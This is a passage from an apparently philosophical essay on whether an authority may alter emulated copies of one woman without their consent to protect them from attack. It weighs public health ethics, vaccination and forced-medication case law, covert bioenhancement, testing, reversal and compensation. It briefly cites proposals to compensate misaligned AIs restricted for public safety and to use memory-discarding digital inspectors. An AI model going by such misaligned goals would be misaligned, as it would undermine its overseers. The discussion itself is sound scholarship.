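Some clans might hold sameness as a religious or philosophical belief. Freedom of thought would protect the belief without exception. Acting on it has weaker protection, and under Article 9 of the European Convention the state may restrict such acts for public safety. A clan could therefore lawfully keep believing that all Miras should be one, even if the law limited how many identical copies it started. But if an authority altered copies who were already running, and justified this by calling their unaltered minds a "practice", it would be using the weaker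 protection to get around the stronger one.

### Whether the freedom ends where others are in danger

Douglas and Forsberg quote John Stuart Mill's remark that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Mill also thought society may restrain people to prevent harm to others, so an authority might claim that Mira's freedom to stay unaltered never included freedom to endanger her siblings.

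A copy who refuses the edit may not endanger others. In the example of a 1% yearly attack, she is one more possible victim, but her refusal does not change anyone else's risk. She could add to the danger indirectly. A large group of identical copies is a more tempting target, and an attacker who captured one unaltered copy could practise on her before attacking the rest, or use her to deceive people who trust her. These effects are real, but each copy's share of them may be tiny. If 400,000 copies already refuse, one more hardly makes the target more attractive. The danger comes mostly from the number of refusals and from the attacker, who is the only one doing anything wrong.

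It also matters whether the danger limits what the right covers or outweighs the right. If Mira never had a right to remain unaltered when others were at risk, the authority would owe her nothing for editing her. If she has the right but the danger outweighs it, the authority must show that the edit is necessary and proportionate, and may owe her compensation. Human rights lawyers usually take the second approach to qualified rights such as Article 8, asking first whether the state has infringed the right and then whether it had a good enough reason. This is better for Mira because the authority must justify the edit to each woman it wants to change. As most lawyers read the European Convention and the International Covenant, no danger can justify an edit that affects what the law counts as thought.

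## Whether security can justify alteration without consent

Suppose 300,000 of Mira's million copies refuse the edit and the authority wants to alter them anyway. Mental integrity and cognitive liberty both count against this, so the authority needs a reason strong enough to override them. Governments already override refusals when protecting a population, for example by quarantining people who feel well, and public health ethicists have proposed tests for when this is acceptable.

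*Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) lists five conditions a policy should meet before it infringes a value such as liberty or privacy.

1. *Effectiveness*: the policy will probably protect the population.
2. *Proportionality*: its benefits outweigh whatever it infringes.
3. *Necessity*: no less troubling policy would reach the same goal.
4. *Least infringement*: the policy restricts people no more than it has to.
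5. *Public justification*: officials explain the policy to the people it affects, with reasons those people could in principle accept.

The third and fourth conditions overlap, and *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* treats them as logically equivalent. Anyone who proposes force has the burden of proof. They need good reasons to believe that the alternatives would fail, but they need not always try them first. For example, rewarding tuberculosis patients for finishing treatment takes priority over locking them up. Childress and colleagues also put voluntary programmes before compulsory ones, and selective before universal ones, whenever the milder kind would reach the goal.

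Because the authority could carry out its plan using only volunteers, it has to show that forcing those who refuse passes these tests, not just that the plan as a whole does.

### What the alteration would prevent

Without alteration, the 1% yearly risk to all million copies means an expected loss of 10,000 copies a year. The effect of using ten variants would depend on how attackers respond to them.

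| | No alteration | One attack a year at most, reaching one variant | A separate attack on each variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Each copy's yearly risk | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of losing 100,000 or more | 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| Yearly chance of losing everyone | 1% | None | 1 in 10^20 |
| Lasting impairments from the edit | None | 2,000 | 2,000 |

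If an attacker still has a 1% chance of success each year but can beat only one variant, the plan prevents an expected 9,000 losses a year. If the two harms are equally bad, this makes up for the 2,000 impairments within months. Every copy also shares in the benefit.

If every variant instead faces its own independent 1% risk, the plan does not reduce expected losses, and attacks that disable a whole variant become more common. The only gain is that the clan will almost certainly never lose everyone in the same year, so the edit benefits the clan as a whole but not the woman who receives it.

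That gain may still be valuable. Surviving copies could keep the clan's promises, look after Mira's brother and repair the disabled copies, and such repairs would benefit even an altered copy who fell victim to an attack. But the authority does not need a million edits to achieve this. If just 10,000 copies volunteered and the attack on unaltered copies did not work on them, no single attack could disable everyone. So the fear of losing the whole clan, though perhaps the most alarming reason for diversification, gives the authority hardly any reason to force it on copies who refuse.

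### How many copies can refuse

Copies that refuse alteration form a group of their own, so up to 10% can refuse before the largest group exceeds 100,000. A few refusals help by making the largest group smaller. If about 9% refuse, there are eleven equal groups of roughly 91,000. Above 10%, the unaltered group is the largest, and at 30% it has 300,000 members, while each variant has 70,000.

Suppose an attacker can beat only one group and chooses the largest. With 30% refusing, expected losses are 3,000 a year, compared with 1,000 if everyone were altered and 10,000 if nobody were. Forcing the refusers would save an expected 2,000 copies a year but cause 600 extra impairments, which might seem to justify force.

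But the refusers bear almost all of that risk. As long as they are the largest group, each of them has a 1% yearly chance of being disabled, and the willing copies have almost none. If the authority altered everyone, the refusers' risk would fall to 0.1% and the willing copies' risk would rise to 0.1%. Because compulsion would protect the refusers from their own decision and make everyone else slightly less safe, the authority could not defend it as preventing harm to others, the usual ground for compulsion in public health. It would have to argue that it may alter a competent woman's mind for her own good.

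Refusal does endanger others if strangers depend on the refusers' work. Patients would suffer if one attack disabled every surgeon in a hospital. The hospital could address this without altering anyone by drawing each shift from several groups. Childress and colleagues accept compulsory screening of donated blood, and of people who may expose others to infection in settings where potential victims cannot protect themselves. By the same reasoning, the authority could set conditions on a few critical jobs and leave the other copies alone.

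### What the figures assume

All the figures for a single attack assume that an attack that beats one variant won't work on the others. If it has a probability *c* of also beating each of the other nine, expected yearly losses are 1,000 × (1 + 9*c*). When *c* is one half, losses are 5,500 and the plan loses half its benefit. When *c* is 1, losses are 10,000, the same as without the plan. Nobody knows what *c* would be for emulated people, but it is likely to be high if the edits change Mira's caution and the attack relies on her love for her brother.

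The figures also depend on the edit not making the attacker better informed or more determined. An attacker who expects ten variants may put in ten times as much effort, which would lead to the separate attacks in the table.

A more serious objection is that an attacker may already hold a stolen unaltered copy. A script perfected on her might fail on altered copies who react differently, but an attacker who knows the range of possible edits could apply each one to the stolen file and practise on all ten variants in private. Keeping secret which copy received which edit would then give little protection, and the plan would delay the attack only for as long as this preparation takes. To resist such an attacker, the edits would have to be hard to reproduce without the authority's equipment, or too numerous for anyone to rehearse against them all. However, the authority would have to prove each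 additional edit harmless.

The plan could therefore fail the test of effectiveness before anyone weighs rights against it. The authority would need evidence about carry-over in particular, because the same edit might be a rescue or a useless injury depending on how much carry-over there is.

### Duties to be vaccinated

Compulsory vaccination is the closest existing case of a state requiring healthy people to accept a small medical risk for everyone's safety. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on a pastor who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. In *Case of Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Czech law that requires parents to vaccinate their children against nine diseases. The authorities had fined one father and kept other families' unvaccinated children out of nursery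 school. The court found no violation of the right to private life, by sixteen votes to one, because solidarity with the most vulnerable could require everyone else to accept "a minimum risk".

Neither decision allowed anyone to vaccinate a person by force. The court's press release, *Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination* (2021), states that nobody could physically enforce the Czech vaccination duty. According to a note on the case in the legal database Lexploria, this was one reason the judges gave the state so much freedom to choose its policy. Vavřička is therefore a precedent for fining a copy who refuses, or perhaps for keeping her out of certain jobs, but not for pausing her and editing her file.

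Mira's edit also carries a larger risk. The Czech government told the court that of about 100,000 children vaccinated each year, five or six suffered serious and possibly lifelong damage. The edit would impair the minds of 200 in every 100,000, more than thirty times as many.

Vaccination usually benefits the person vaccinated as well as others. Savulescu (2020), in *Good reasons to vaccinate*, argues that a state may make a vaccine compulsory if the threat is grave, the vaccine is safe and effective, compulsion has a better balance of costs and benefits than the alternatives, and the penalties are proportionate. He thinks the case is strongest when the vaccine both protects the individual and reduces transmission. *COVID-19 vaccine boosters for young adults* goes further, arguing that severe restrictions on liberty need both kinds of benefit. Mira's edit may provide only one. If every variant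 faces its own attack, the edit does not protect her. If attackers target the largest group, altering a refuser protects her but not the others.

Unlike a person with measles, an unaltered copy does not infect anyone. Vaccination also works best when nearly everyone takes part. Savulescu cites estimates that up to 82% of people might have to be immune before COVID-19 stopped spreading. Altering copies provides security by making them differ from one another, so it can deliver much of its benefit with much lower participation.

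Savulescu also relies on a *duty of easy rescue*, which holds that people ought to benefit the community greatly when they can do so with little sacrifice. A 0.2% chance of lasting mental impairment is hard to call a small sacrifice. He observes that states have imposed far greater risks through conscription when a whole population was in danger. Conscription is the better comparison for an edit that protects only the clan, because both put some people at risk so that others survive. But a conscript may return home with her convictions intact, and armies have traditionally allowed some objectors to do other work.

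### Medicating people against their will

Courts have sometimes allowed the state to act directly on an unwilling person's mind. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a prison may give antipsychotic drugs to a seriously mentally ill prisoner without his consent if he is dangerous to himself or others and the treatment is in his medical interest. *Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned a dentist accused of fraud who was too ill to stand trial. The court said the government could medicate such a defendant against his will only if this served an important public interest, the drugs were likely to make him fit for trial without side effects that would undermine his defence, no less intrusive method would work, and the treatment was medically appropriate for him.

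Both cases require a finding about one particular patient. Mira's authority would instead make one decision about a million healthy women, none of whom is dangerous. An edit that does not benefit a copy could hardly count as being in her medical interest, and unlike most effects of a drug, it would not wear off when the treatment stopped. The rules fit much better after an attack has succeeded. If an attacker has turned a copy into a tool for deceiving her siblings, she may be dangerous, and an edit that restores her earlier state is treatment. That would justify repairing her, but not making her different from the others.

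Some philosophers would extend compulsory treatment to criminals. Thomas Douglas tentatively concluded that if the state may imprison an offender, bodily integrity does not rule out giving him drugs that act on his brain to make him less likely to reoffend. Douglas has since defended a right against mental interference. In *Objections to Coercive Neurocorrectives for Criminal Offenders*, Kirchmair (2019) replies that few legal systems punish people solely to rehabilitate them, and that such treatment would breach the absolute ban on inhuman or degrading treatment in the European Convention on Human Rights. Douglas's argument also depends on the claim that committing a crime can make someone liable to such treatment, so it does not cover Mira's copies, who resemble one another but have committed no crime.

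### Compulsory moral improvement

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the proposal most like mandated diversification in scale. They argued in 2008 that technology is making it possible for one person to cause *ultimate harm*, meaning the end of humanity or a future so bad that life is not worth living. They concluded that humanity needs *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs or other biological means to give people better motives, and that it should be compulsory if it ever becomes safe.

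Vojin Rakić replies that taking away people's free will would be a kind of ultimate harm. He adds that some enhancements, such as the hormone oxytocin, would improve behaviour only in people who also reflect on what they ought to do, and that compulsion undermines this reflection. John Harris also fears a loss of freedom, and of virtue with it, and would rather make people better at reasoning. In *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement does not necessarily reduce freedom. Their imaginary God Machine makes people behave well by undermining their freedom, and they do not count it as moral enhancement.

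Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, their argument supports changing the people who might do the harm, not the potential victims whom the authority proposes to change. Their programme also has to reach everyone, since a single unenhanced person could cause the catastrophe, whereas Mira's clan can tolerate refusals. And if the authority gave every copy the same improved motives, attackers would have another shared trait to study, such as unusual compassion, which they could exploit across a million copies.

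### A programme that nobody knows about

The authority might try to avoid refusals by telling no one. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Crutchfield (2019) argues that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, which he does not claim, the state ought to hide it. The state might, for example, give it to children with their vaccines and leave it out of their records. Crutchfield assumes that the enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm.

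Crutchfield compares open and hidden programmes on the values that public health ethicists use. He argues that a hidden programme is more likely to prevent the disaster, because people can't evade a programme they don't know about. Secrecy also spares people the distress of knowing that the state has overridden their wishes. The state doesn't need fines or prison because nobody resists, and everyone is treated alike because nobody can buy an exemption. He even claims that secrecy is better for autonomy, because people will more easily accept their new motives as their own if they don't know where the motives came from. He concedes that an open programme does better on transparency, and probably on trust and solidarity, but regards these as less central than utility, liberty, equality and fairness.

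Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, disputes both halves of this argument. He would allow a state to restrict liberty for public health only when it can identify the harm, knows how the harm would come about, and has direct evidence that it is imminent. Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, answers that these conditions would rule out tobacco taxes, fluoridated water and quarantine for a newly discovered disease. This is a good objection to applying Zambrano's conditions to all public health measures, but a state may reasonably need stronger evidence to alter someone's mind than to tax cigarettes, which leaves the smoker's mind as it was. A threat with a 1% yearly chance would probably not meet the imminence condition.

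Zambrano also imagines an evil genius who secretly makes people's motives worse. If motives are authentic whenever people accept them as their own, the victims' new cruelty is authentic too. Crutchfield accepts this. He says that all our mental states have outside causes, and that a display of watermelons at the front of a shop also gives people desires they did not choose. But a shopper can walk past the watermelons, and she can find out that the shop put them there. An account of authenticity is useless for protecting Mira from attackers if it provides no way to distinguish their edits from the authority's.

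Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, questions how much safety secrecy would add, using the hypothetical example of a government disguising COVID-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only about 3% of people in Britain were refusing the COVID-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the deception would have achieved very little, and its discovery could have been disastrous for public trust. Secrecy also prevents people from refusing a programme that many of them might have welcomed.

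His point about the size of the gain is especially strong for Mira. Crutchfield mainly argues that refusers make a programme less effective, but up to 10% of Mira's copies can refuse without pushing the largest group above 100,000. The authority can also hide useful details from attackers by keeping the draw secret, even though everyone knows about the programme.

The alteration would also be hard to keep secret. Mira's copies remember the same life, so each can be compared with a million nearly identical others. If 100,000 of them became warier in the same week, the other copies would notice, and anyone with an old saved state could compare the files. Until the alteration was discovered, the impaired copies would not know why they were struggling, and anyone treating them would look for the wrong cause.

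A hidden programme would also damage security. The authority would need a way to change minds without setting off any alarm, and an attacker who found it could use it too. Copies who discovered an edit could not tell whether the authority or an enemy had made it.

Crutchfield points out that his argument can also be reversed. If a compulsory programme ought to be hidden, and hiding it is unacceptable, then it should not be compulsory. That is the better conclusion for Mira's clan.

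### Measures to try before force

The tests of necessity and least infringement require the authority to consider milder measures. The table ranks these measures roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What it restricts | What it could do for Mira's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Protect interfaces | Very little | Lowers the 1% risk for altered and unaltered copies alike |
| Ask for volunteers | Nothing | 10,000 could prevent a total loss, and 900,000 bring the largest group down to 100,000 |
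| Pay volunteers | Nothing, if the price is fair | Brings in more of them |
| Limit the number of copies | The growth of the clan and its employers' choices | Stops the largest group from growing |
| Isolate copies during an attack | Contact with outsiders, for a while | Gives engineers time to find a defence |
| Alter only new copies | The minds of copies not yet started | Shrinks the unaltered group slowly |
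| Penalise refusal | Money, or access to some jobs | Adds reluctant participants |

An *interface* is any route by which something from outside reaches a copy's mind, such as a phone line, a message or the software that loads her file. If the danger is a forged call from Mira's brother, the authority could require callers to prove who they are, or delay any request for a password until a second person has checked it. Halving the chance of an attack this way would halve every copy's risk without impairing anyone. A flaw in a filter that everyone uses exposes everyone, as a flaw shared by identical minds does, but engineers can run several different filters without anyone having to become a different person.

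Volunteers can achieve much of what the authority wants. If half the copies agree, the expected loss from an attack on the largest group falls from 10,000 a year to 5,000. Savulescu prefers paying volunteers to compelling people when the risks of a vaccine are uncertain. He denies that payment is coercive, because it adds an option and takes none away. He also thinks that a vaccine safe enough to offer for free is safe enough to pay people to take. *Ethical implications of economic compensation for voluntary medical male circumcision* applies the five tests to payments for HIV prevention. It also ranks payment above a legal mandate, but raises the question of whether something less troubling would work as well.

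Savulescu recognises that payment becomes exploitation if people accept an unfair price because injustice has left them vulnerable, and he proposes a fair minimum price. Copies need this protection more than other workers do, because copies from one saved state will probably accept much the same sum. An employer could find the lowest price that one of them would take and offer it to the other 999,999. An independent body could instead base the price on what dangerous jobs pay for comparable risks. The authority could also pay in kind, for example by guaranteeing hardware for longer.

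Limits on copying address the cause of the problem, which is that so many workers are copies of one person. An employer who needs a million programmers could hire ten different people and run 100,000 copies of each. One attack would then reach about as many workers as under the plan for ten variants, and nobody would be impaired. Ten people who grew up in different families would probably also differ more than ten edited versions of one woman. However, nine of them may be slightly worse at programming than Mira. If the authority rejects this option, it is altering minds largely to save an employer money, and it should say so when it justifies the policy in public.

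Such a limit comes too late for the million copies already running, since the authority must not delete 900,000 people to meet it. It could forbid further starts and let the number fall as copies retire. If altered copies replaced 100,000 retiring copies a year, the unaltered group would shrink to 100,000 in nine years. This would alter no one who is already running. But a new copy can still have a complaint about an edit made without her agreement, so the authority should do this only with the consent of the woman whose state it saves.

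If an attack seems imminent, the authority could cut copies off from unverified callers for a few days. This resembles quarantine. The restriction is serious, and a copy may miss a real call from her brother, but it is temporary and changes neither who she is nor how she feels about him. Penalties come last on the list because they put pressure on a copy's choice about her own mind. A small fine might be defensible by analogy with Vavřička. Taking away a copy's hardware would not be, since she cannot live without it.

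### When a catastrophe might override a refusal

An authority that had tried all this could still argue that forced alteration was the lesser evil. Bradley and Saad consider three such arguments that OpenMind might use to excuse its treatment of Emma. If it treated her well, less ethical rivals might overtake it, unsafe emulations might take power from humanity, or the harm to civilisation from the delay might outweigh the harm to Emma.

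Bradley and Saad think our first response should be scepticism, because people have committed many atrocities against outsiders in the name of protecting their own group. The argument about rivals also tends to be self-fulfilling, since companies create the race themselves if they all mistreat their emulations for fear that others will get ahead. They deny that a company can plead self-defence against a danger it knowingly created. Whoever started a million identical copies of Mira because it was profitable is in a similar position, and should bear the burden of making them safe before any of the copies do. Bradley and Saad say that such treatment is harder to justify than it looks, not that it could never be justified.

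Some philosophers would allow a catastrophe to meet that burden. *Threshold deontology*, which Michael Moore has defended, holds that it is wrong to violate one person's rights merely to produce a better total, but that a sufficiently terrible outcome can override those rights. This explains why most people would refuse to sacrifice one innocent person to save two, but would do it to save a whole city. Larry Alexander objects that any threshold seems arbitrary and has strange results close to it. If the threshold were a million lives, the authority could not alter an unwilling copy when 999,999 people were in danger, but could do so as soon as someone started running one more emulation that was also in danger.

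The threshold must also account for probability. Discussing ultimate harm, Crutchfield suggests that a 50% chance would be enough to trigger a compulsory programme and that a 0.1% chance would not. Mira's 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade, lies between the two, and people who find both of his cases obvious could reasonably disagree about hers.

But the threshold depends on how much of the danger only force would remove, so the authority cannot meet it just by citing the million people in danger. If 10,000 volunteers are enough to save the clan from extinction, the prospect of extinction does not justify altering anyone else. If refusers mainly endanger themselves, altering them does not mainly protect others, however many refusers there are.

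Suppose the danger is much greater, and the authority learns that an attacker has a working script and a 50% chance of using it within a month. The edit carries only a 0.2% risk of impairment, so almost anyone who believed the warning would agree to it. Force would matter only if the copies disbelieved the warning, and because they think alike, they might all disbelieve it. Even then, the authority could isolate them while it produced better evidence.

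A case for force remains if almost none of the copies will volunteer, nobody else can take over their work, and they cannot be isolated, perhaps because they run hospitals or power stations that cannot do without them for a month. The threat must be to other people as well as to the copies who refuse, and the authority must have strong evidence that the edit stops this particular attack. The authority could then alter the smallest number of copies that keeps those services running, choosing them by lot and offering each the least intrusive edit that works. It would still be wronging them, or at least using them for other people's safety. A court should therefore have to approve the order, which should lapse when the danger ends.

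## Testing an alteration, reviewing it and undoing it

A court that has to approve an edit will ask for evidence that it stops the attack and impairs only 0.2% of copies. Engineers could not work this out from the design, because nobody can predict how changing thousands of connections will affect a whole mind. Testing the edit on a crude model would harm no one but might miss the impairment. If faithful emulations are conscious, a model accurate enough to reveal the impairment would be a person, and the test would impair that person.

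### What a trial costs

Shulman expects developers to alter emulations in ways that mimic drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes, and warns that most such experiments would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. He is writing about edits for productivity, but edits for security would change the same minds. Suppose engineers have fifty candidate edits, forty of which would harm any copy that received them. Trying each edit on one copy first would injure 40 people, instead of the 4,000 injured by trying each on 100 copies at once.

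Detecting rare harms takes much larger trials. To be 95% confident that an edit impairs fewer than 0.2% of copies, testers would need about 1,500 independent trials with no impairments, or 15,000 for ten variants. If the true rate is close to 0.2%, they will probably see about three impairments per 1,500 copies and need an even larger trial. The copies must also differ from one another. Software that starts from the same file and receives the same inputs will normally do the same thing, so 1,500 fresh copies of Mira are closer to one test subject than to 1,500. Copies who have lived apart for years would make better subjects, but they also have more to lose.

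Some harms may take years to appear. A copy running at a hundred times normal speed could live through ten years in about five weeks, which would let the authority check for such harms quickly. But she would spend those ten years among other test copies, unable to hold a normal conversation with her brother.

Testers may also not know what to look for. Bradley and Saad warn of *alien harms*, kinds of suffering that humans cannot undergo or even imagine, which a checklist of psychiatric symptoms might miss. Medicine has often neglected even familiar psychological harms. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications relevant to removing brain and spinal implants and found none that systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal. Mira's testers should record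 her abilities, and what she says matters to her, before changing anything. They should test only volunteers, and tell them that the first copies face a much higher risk than later ones.

### What the authority owes a failed copy

Shulman writes that the ability to delete failed experiments and reuse their computing power would be "essential" to this kind of exploration. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) says that if other copies exist, deleting one seems "at worst like property damage", because someone can restore her from backup. McKenzie and colleagues cite a similar view, that deleting a branch may be permissible as long as the memories persist.

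The backup of a test copy holds Mira as she was before the edit, so it lacks whatever the copy lived through afterwards. That may be only ten confused minutes, or it may be ten years of testing. Bradley and Saad doubt that OpenMind could plead self-defence for deleting copies of Emma. They think its most promising defence is that her other suffering made continued existence worse for her than destruction. The company could hardly use that defence to justify the suffering itself.

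Mercy is also a weak reason to delete someone whom engineers can pause, because pausing stops her pain just as completely and leaves open the chance of a cure. Deletion's one advantage for her is that nobody can steal her file and wake her. A copy who fears this more than she hopes for a cure should be free to choose deletion while she is competent.

Storing a copy raises problems of its own. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg says that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of", and that he is uncertain whether scientists may store them while trying to make a better version. He also asked Gizmodo whether we would indefinitely store an emulation whose existence is not worth experiencing. Cost is a poor reason to refuse storage. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers of today's most advanced AI systems could reasonably spend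 about 0.1% of what it costs to run them on preserving their states. But a copy whom nobody ever wakes is hardly better off than a deleted one, so a stored copy needs a guardian outside the authority, a date for reviewing her case and stated conditions for waking her. A copy who can say that she wants to keep running should not go into storage.

Keeping her running and supporting her is the obvious choice if she can still enjoy her life. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, argues that if we may not let a biological human die in a given condition, we may not switch off an emulation in that condition either. He concedes that this could leave many emulation "patients" who need resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Researchers who implant brain devices face a similar problem when a trial ends. Vooijs and colleagues report that some accept a *duty of non-abandonment* to keep caring for participants,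 while others reply that lifelong care could make the research unaffordable.

The reply is weak in Mira's case. If none of the 2,000 impaired copies could work and each needed a full-time carer, the clan would lose the labour of 4,000 of its million copies, or 0.4%. The authority can set aside money to cover this loss before the first trial, and it cannot afford the programme unless it can do so.

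Repair would be better than any of these if it worked, but it is another experiment. Engineers should save the failed copy's state, then try the most promising repair on the copy herself, with her agreement if she can give it. Testing ten repairs on ten duplicates of her would create ten more people with the condition the engineers were trying to cure. Undoing an intervention can also be dangerous. Vooijs and colleagues describe a few Parkinson's patients who went into life-threatening crises after surgeons removed their brain stimulators.

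### A review by the earlier Mira

Bostrom and Shulman propose, as one safeguard against the misuse of mental modification, that earlier saved states evaluate later changes and approve or veto them "after observing their effects". Biological patients cannot consult a former self in this way. The idea is appealing because the reviewer's values date from before the edit, so the edit cannot have made her more likely to approve it. But the proposal is one line long and gives no procedure.

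Suppose the authority edits 10,000 volunteers and then waits a year. If 0.2% are impaired, about 20 people have suffered, and a veto then would spare the other 1,980 whom the full programme would be expected to impair.

The reviewer should be a Mira who agreed to the task just before someone saved her state. An outside body would record a digital fingerprint of the saved file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes it. The authority would have to name the file in advance, since otherwise it could search through years of saved states for the most favourable reviewer. Waking twenty reviewers from one file would mostly produce the same opinion twenty times. Three reviewers whose lives had diverged would be more useful, especially if one had refused the edit.

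The reviewers should meet the impaired copies first, because an authority would be most tempted to leave them out. They would then talk to altered copies chosen by lot, mixed with unaltered siblings who had lived through the same year, without being told which were which. Without this comparison, reviewers might blame the edit for changes that a year of ordinary life had caused. Afterwards they would see all the test results and the latest evidence about attacks, since they have missed a year of news.

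Even so, a Mira just restored from storage may be too harsh, because she may dislike any version of herself that she does not recognise. She should give her reasons, and the altered copies should have a chance to answer them.

Her veto should stop the authority from using the edit on anyone else, including copies started from her own file. It should not let her change the copies who already have the edit, because they, not she, have to live with the result. Even if she approves the edit, the authority still needs each further copy's consent.

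After the review she is a running person with memories of her own. The authority might prefer to delete her and keep the original file. Bostrom and Shulman describe digital inspectors who audit private computers and discard their memories once they have reported, and a reviewer could work the same way. She would lose either the days of the review or her life, depending on which theory of identity is right, so she should decide for herself whether to be deleted, before the save and again after the review. The authority can easily keep three more people running, and it should promise to do so whatever they conclude, because a reviewer who expects deletion after an unwelcome verdict is not independent.

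### When the altered copy wants to stay as she is

Suppose engineers made one copy calmer three years ago. The reviewer notices that this copy rarely rings her brother, and wants the edit undone. The copy answers that she used to ring him because she was anxious, that she still loves him, and that she doesn't want to be that anxious again.

Deep brain stimulation provides the closest human cases. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* compares it to an on/off switch between two ways of functioning. Some patients call the effect "a second birth", some no longer feel like themselves, and in many cases nobody notices any change in personality.

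Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator left him permanently manic. Medication did not help, and while the device was on, he was not competent to give informed consent. Richter thinks instructions written in advance could guide doctors in such cases. But if a patient can still make decisions after his personality has changed, Richter thinks removing the device would be far too intrusive, even if the patient had asked beforehand for its removal after a grave change.

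Another patient, known as Patient R, lost an implant she wanted to keep. According to Vooijs and colleagues, she had an experimental device to control her epileptic seizures and felt that she and it "became one". When the trial ran out of money, she considered a second mortgage to keep the device. She eventually agreed to its removal, and described switching it off as the beginning of a period of mourning. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, ask whether such cases raise human rights issues. They argue that consent to an implant does not cover its removal, and that doctors need fresh consent from the person who now lives with it.

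Both cases favour the altered copy. If the authority edited her by force, she differs from Patient R, who chose her implant. But changing her without consent a second time would not make up for the first.

Reversing an edit can be a cure, a second alteration or a killing, depending partly on the method. Engineers might remove the edit but keep the memories the copy has formed since. This is a cure if she asks for it, or if the edit has left her too confused to decide and she would want it undone. If she is competent and refuses, it is a second alteration, made without her consent, whether she has lived with the edit for an hour or three years. The longer she has lived with it, the more habits and relationships the reversal could disrupt.

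Engineers might instead replace her with the file from before the edit, and then the time since the edit matters much more. After an hour, she would lose about as much as someone who forgets an evening, at least on psychological views of identity. After three years, she has friends and memories that no other copy shares, and bringing back the old Mira is no substitute for her own survival. Because there is no exact moment at which forgetting becomes killing, a cautious rule would treat forced replacement as killing once she has formed any memory or attachment she would seriously mind losing, which might take only a day. The rule should count the time she has lived through rather than calendar time, because copies can run at different speeds.

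The Dutch patient could be in only one state at a time, but Mira's case can be resolved by letting both the unaltered reviewer and the altered copy go on living. The authority would have to find hardware and work for the reviewer, because she cannot claim the altered copy's job. The reviewer's remaining complaint would be that a calmer Mira exists, which is not a good enough reason to alter someone else's mind.

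### Edits that remove the wish to reverse them

An altered copy's refusal to have an edit undone counts for less if the edit caused the refusal. An edit can remove the wish for reversal without being designed to. If it makes Mira content with whatever she has, she will be content with the edit too. Partly because of this danger, Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early.

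Talking to her may not reveal the problem, since a contented woman can give sensible reasons for keeping the edit. Testers would learn more by comparing everyone who received it. If the copies whose lives are going well want to keep the edit and those whose lives are going badly ask for reversal, their answers probably reflect their circumstances. If even the copies who have lost their jobs, friends and sleep refuse reversal, the edit has probably removed the wish to undo it. The authority should make this comparison during the trial and abandon any edit that fails it.

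If such an edit is already in use, engineers could remove only the part that stops her from wanting reversal, and then ask her again. This would still alter her without consent, so a court should have to approve it, but it is a much smaller change than full reversal and leaves the main decision to her. If she still prefers to be calm, the calming part of the edit should stay. Sometimes engineers won't be able to separate the calm from the unwillingness to reverse it, so nobody can find out what she would otherwise have wanted. In that case, the court should normally leave her as she is and preserve the means of reversing the edit, so that it can still correct its decision later.

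### Compensation

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with ours, if it restricts them for public safety. They think the case is especially strong when society can compensate them after the need for intense safety measures has passed. Preserving copies of the AIs' states would make this possible. Mira's copies have a stronger claim to compensation because they are the potential victims, whereas the AIs might themselves be dangerous.

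The authority would owe the most compensation to copies it impaired or altered against their will, and some to copies it forbids to change back. Storing a copy whose test alteration failed at least lets the authority compensate her later, which it cannot do if it deletes her.

Stored copies can wait for payment, but running copies need help now, and an authority that can postpone payment may never pay. Giving each of the 2,000 impaired copies $100,000 would cost $200 million, or about $200 from each of the other 998,000 copies. It would be fairer to charge the employers who profited from running so many identical workers. Impaired copies should not have to prove that the edit caused their injuries, because the authority holds most of the evidence.

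Money may also be of little use to them. Bradley and Saad point out that depositing Emma's wages in an account would not make her treatment fair if she could not readily use the money or look for other work. An impaired copy might need guaranteed hardware, a carer and research into repairs more than money.

### Records and appeals

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) treats protecting emulated people as mainly a matter of designing institutions. He uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which a person is vulnerable to someone if she needs something that only he can give and he is free to withhold it. She becomes less vulnerable if she has several independent sources of help, or if rules limit what each may refuse. Chomanski concludes that competing institutions would probably protect emulated people better than a single central one.

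The authority should therefore not have sole control of Mira's saved state and of the engineers who can repair her while also judging her complaints. At least two outside bodies should keep a record of its work. The record would contain the fingerprint of each file before and after an edit, every trial (including the failures), every deletion, and the reviewers' verdicts with their reasons. A list of successful edits alone would leave out the people harmed or deleted in developing them.

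These records would also contain settings that an attacker could use. A digital inspector of the kind Bostrom and Shulman describe could read everything, report whether the authority had broken the rules, and discard the rest. They suggest publishing the inspector's source code so that everyone can check how it works. If the inspector is a person, she would have to agree to lose her memories of the records.

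An official inside the authority could speak for the copies, but Bradley and Saad think such a representative would be far from enough for Emma, whose life also depends on laws and markets outside the company. General mental health laws may not be enough either. In *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019) explain how doctors in England and Wales could then lawfully use deep brain stimulation on a psychiatric patient without consent, and they argue for safeguards specific to the procedure. Altering emulated people would likewise need its own rules, because older laws may not cover editing a file.

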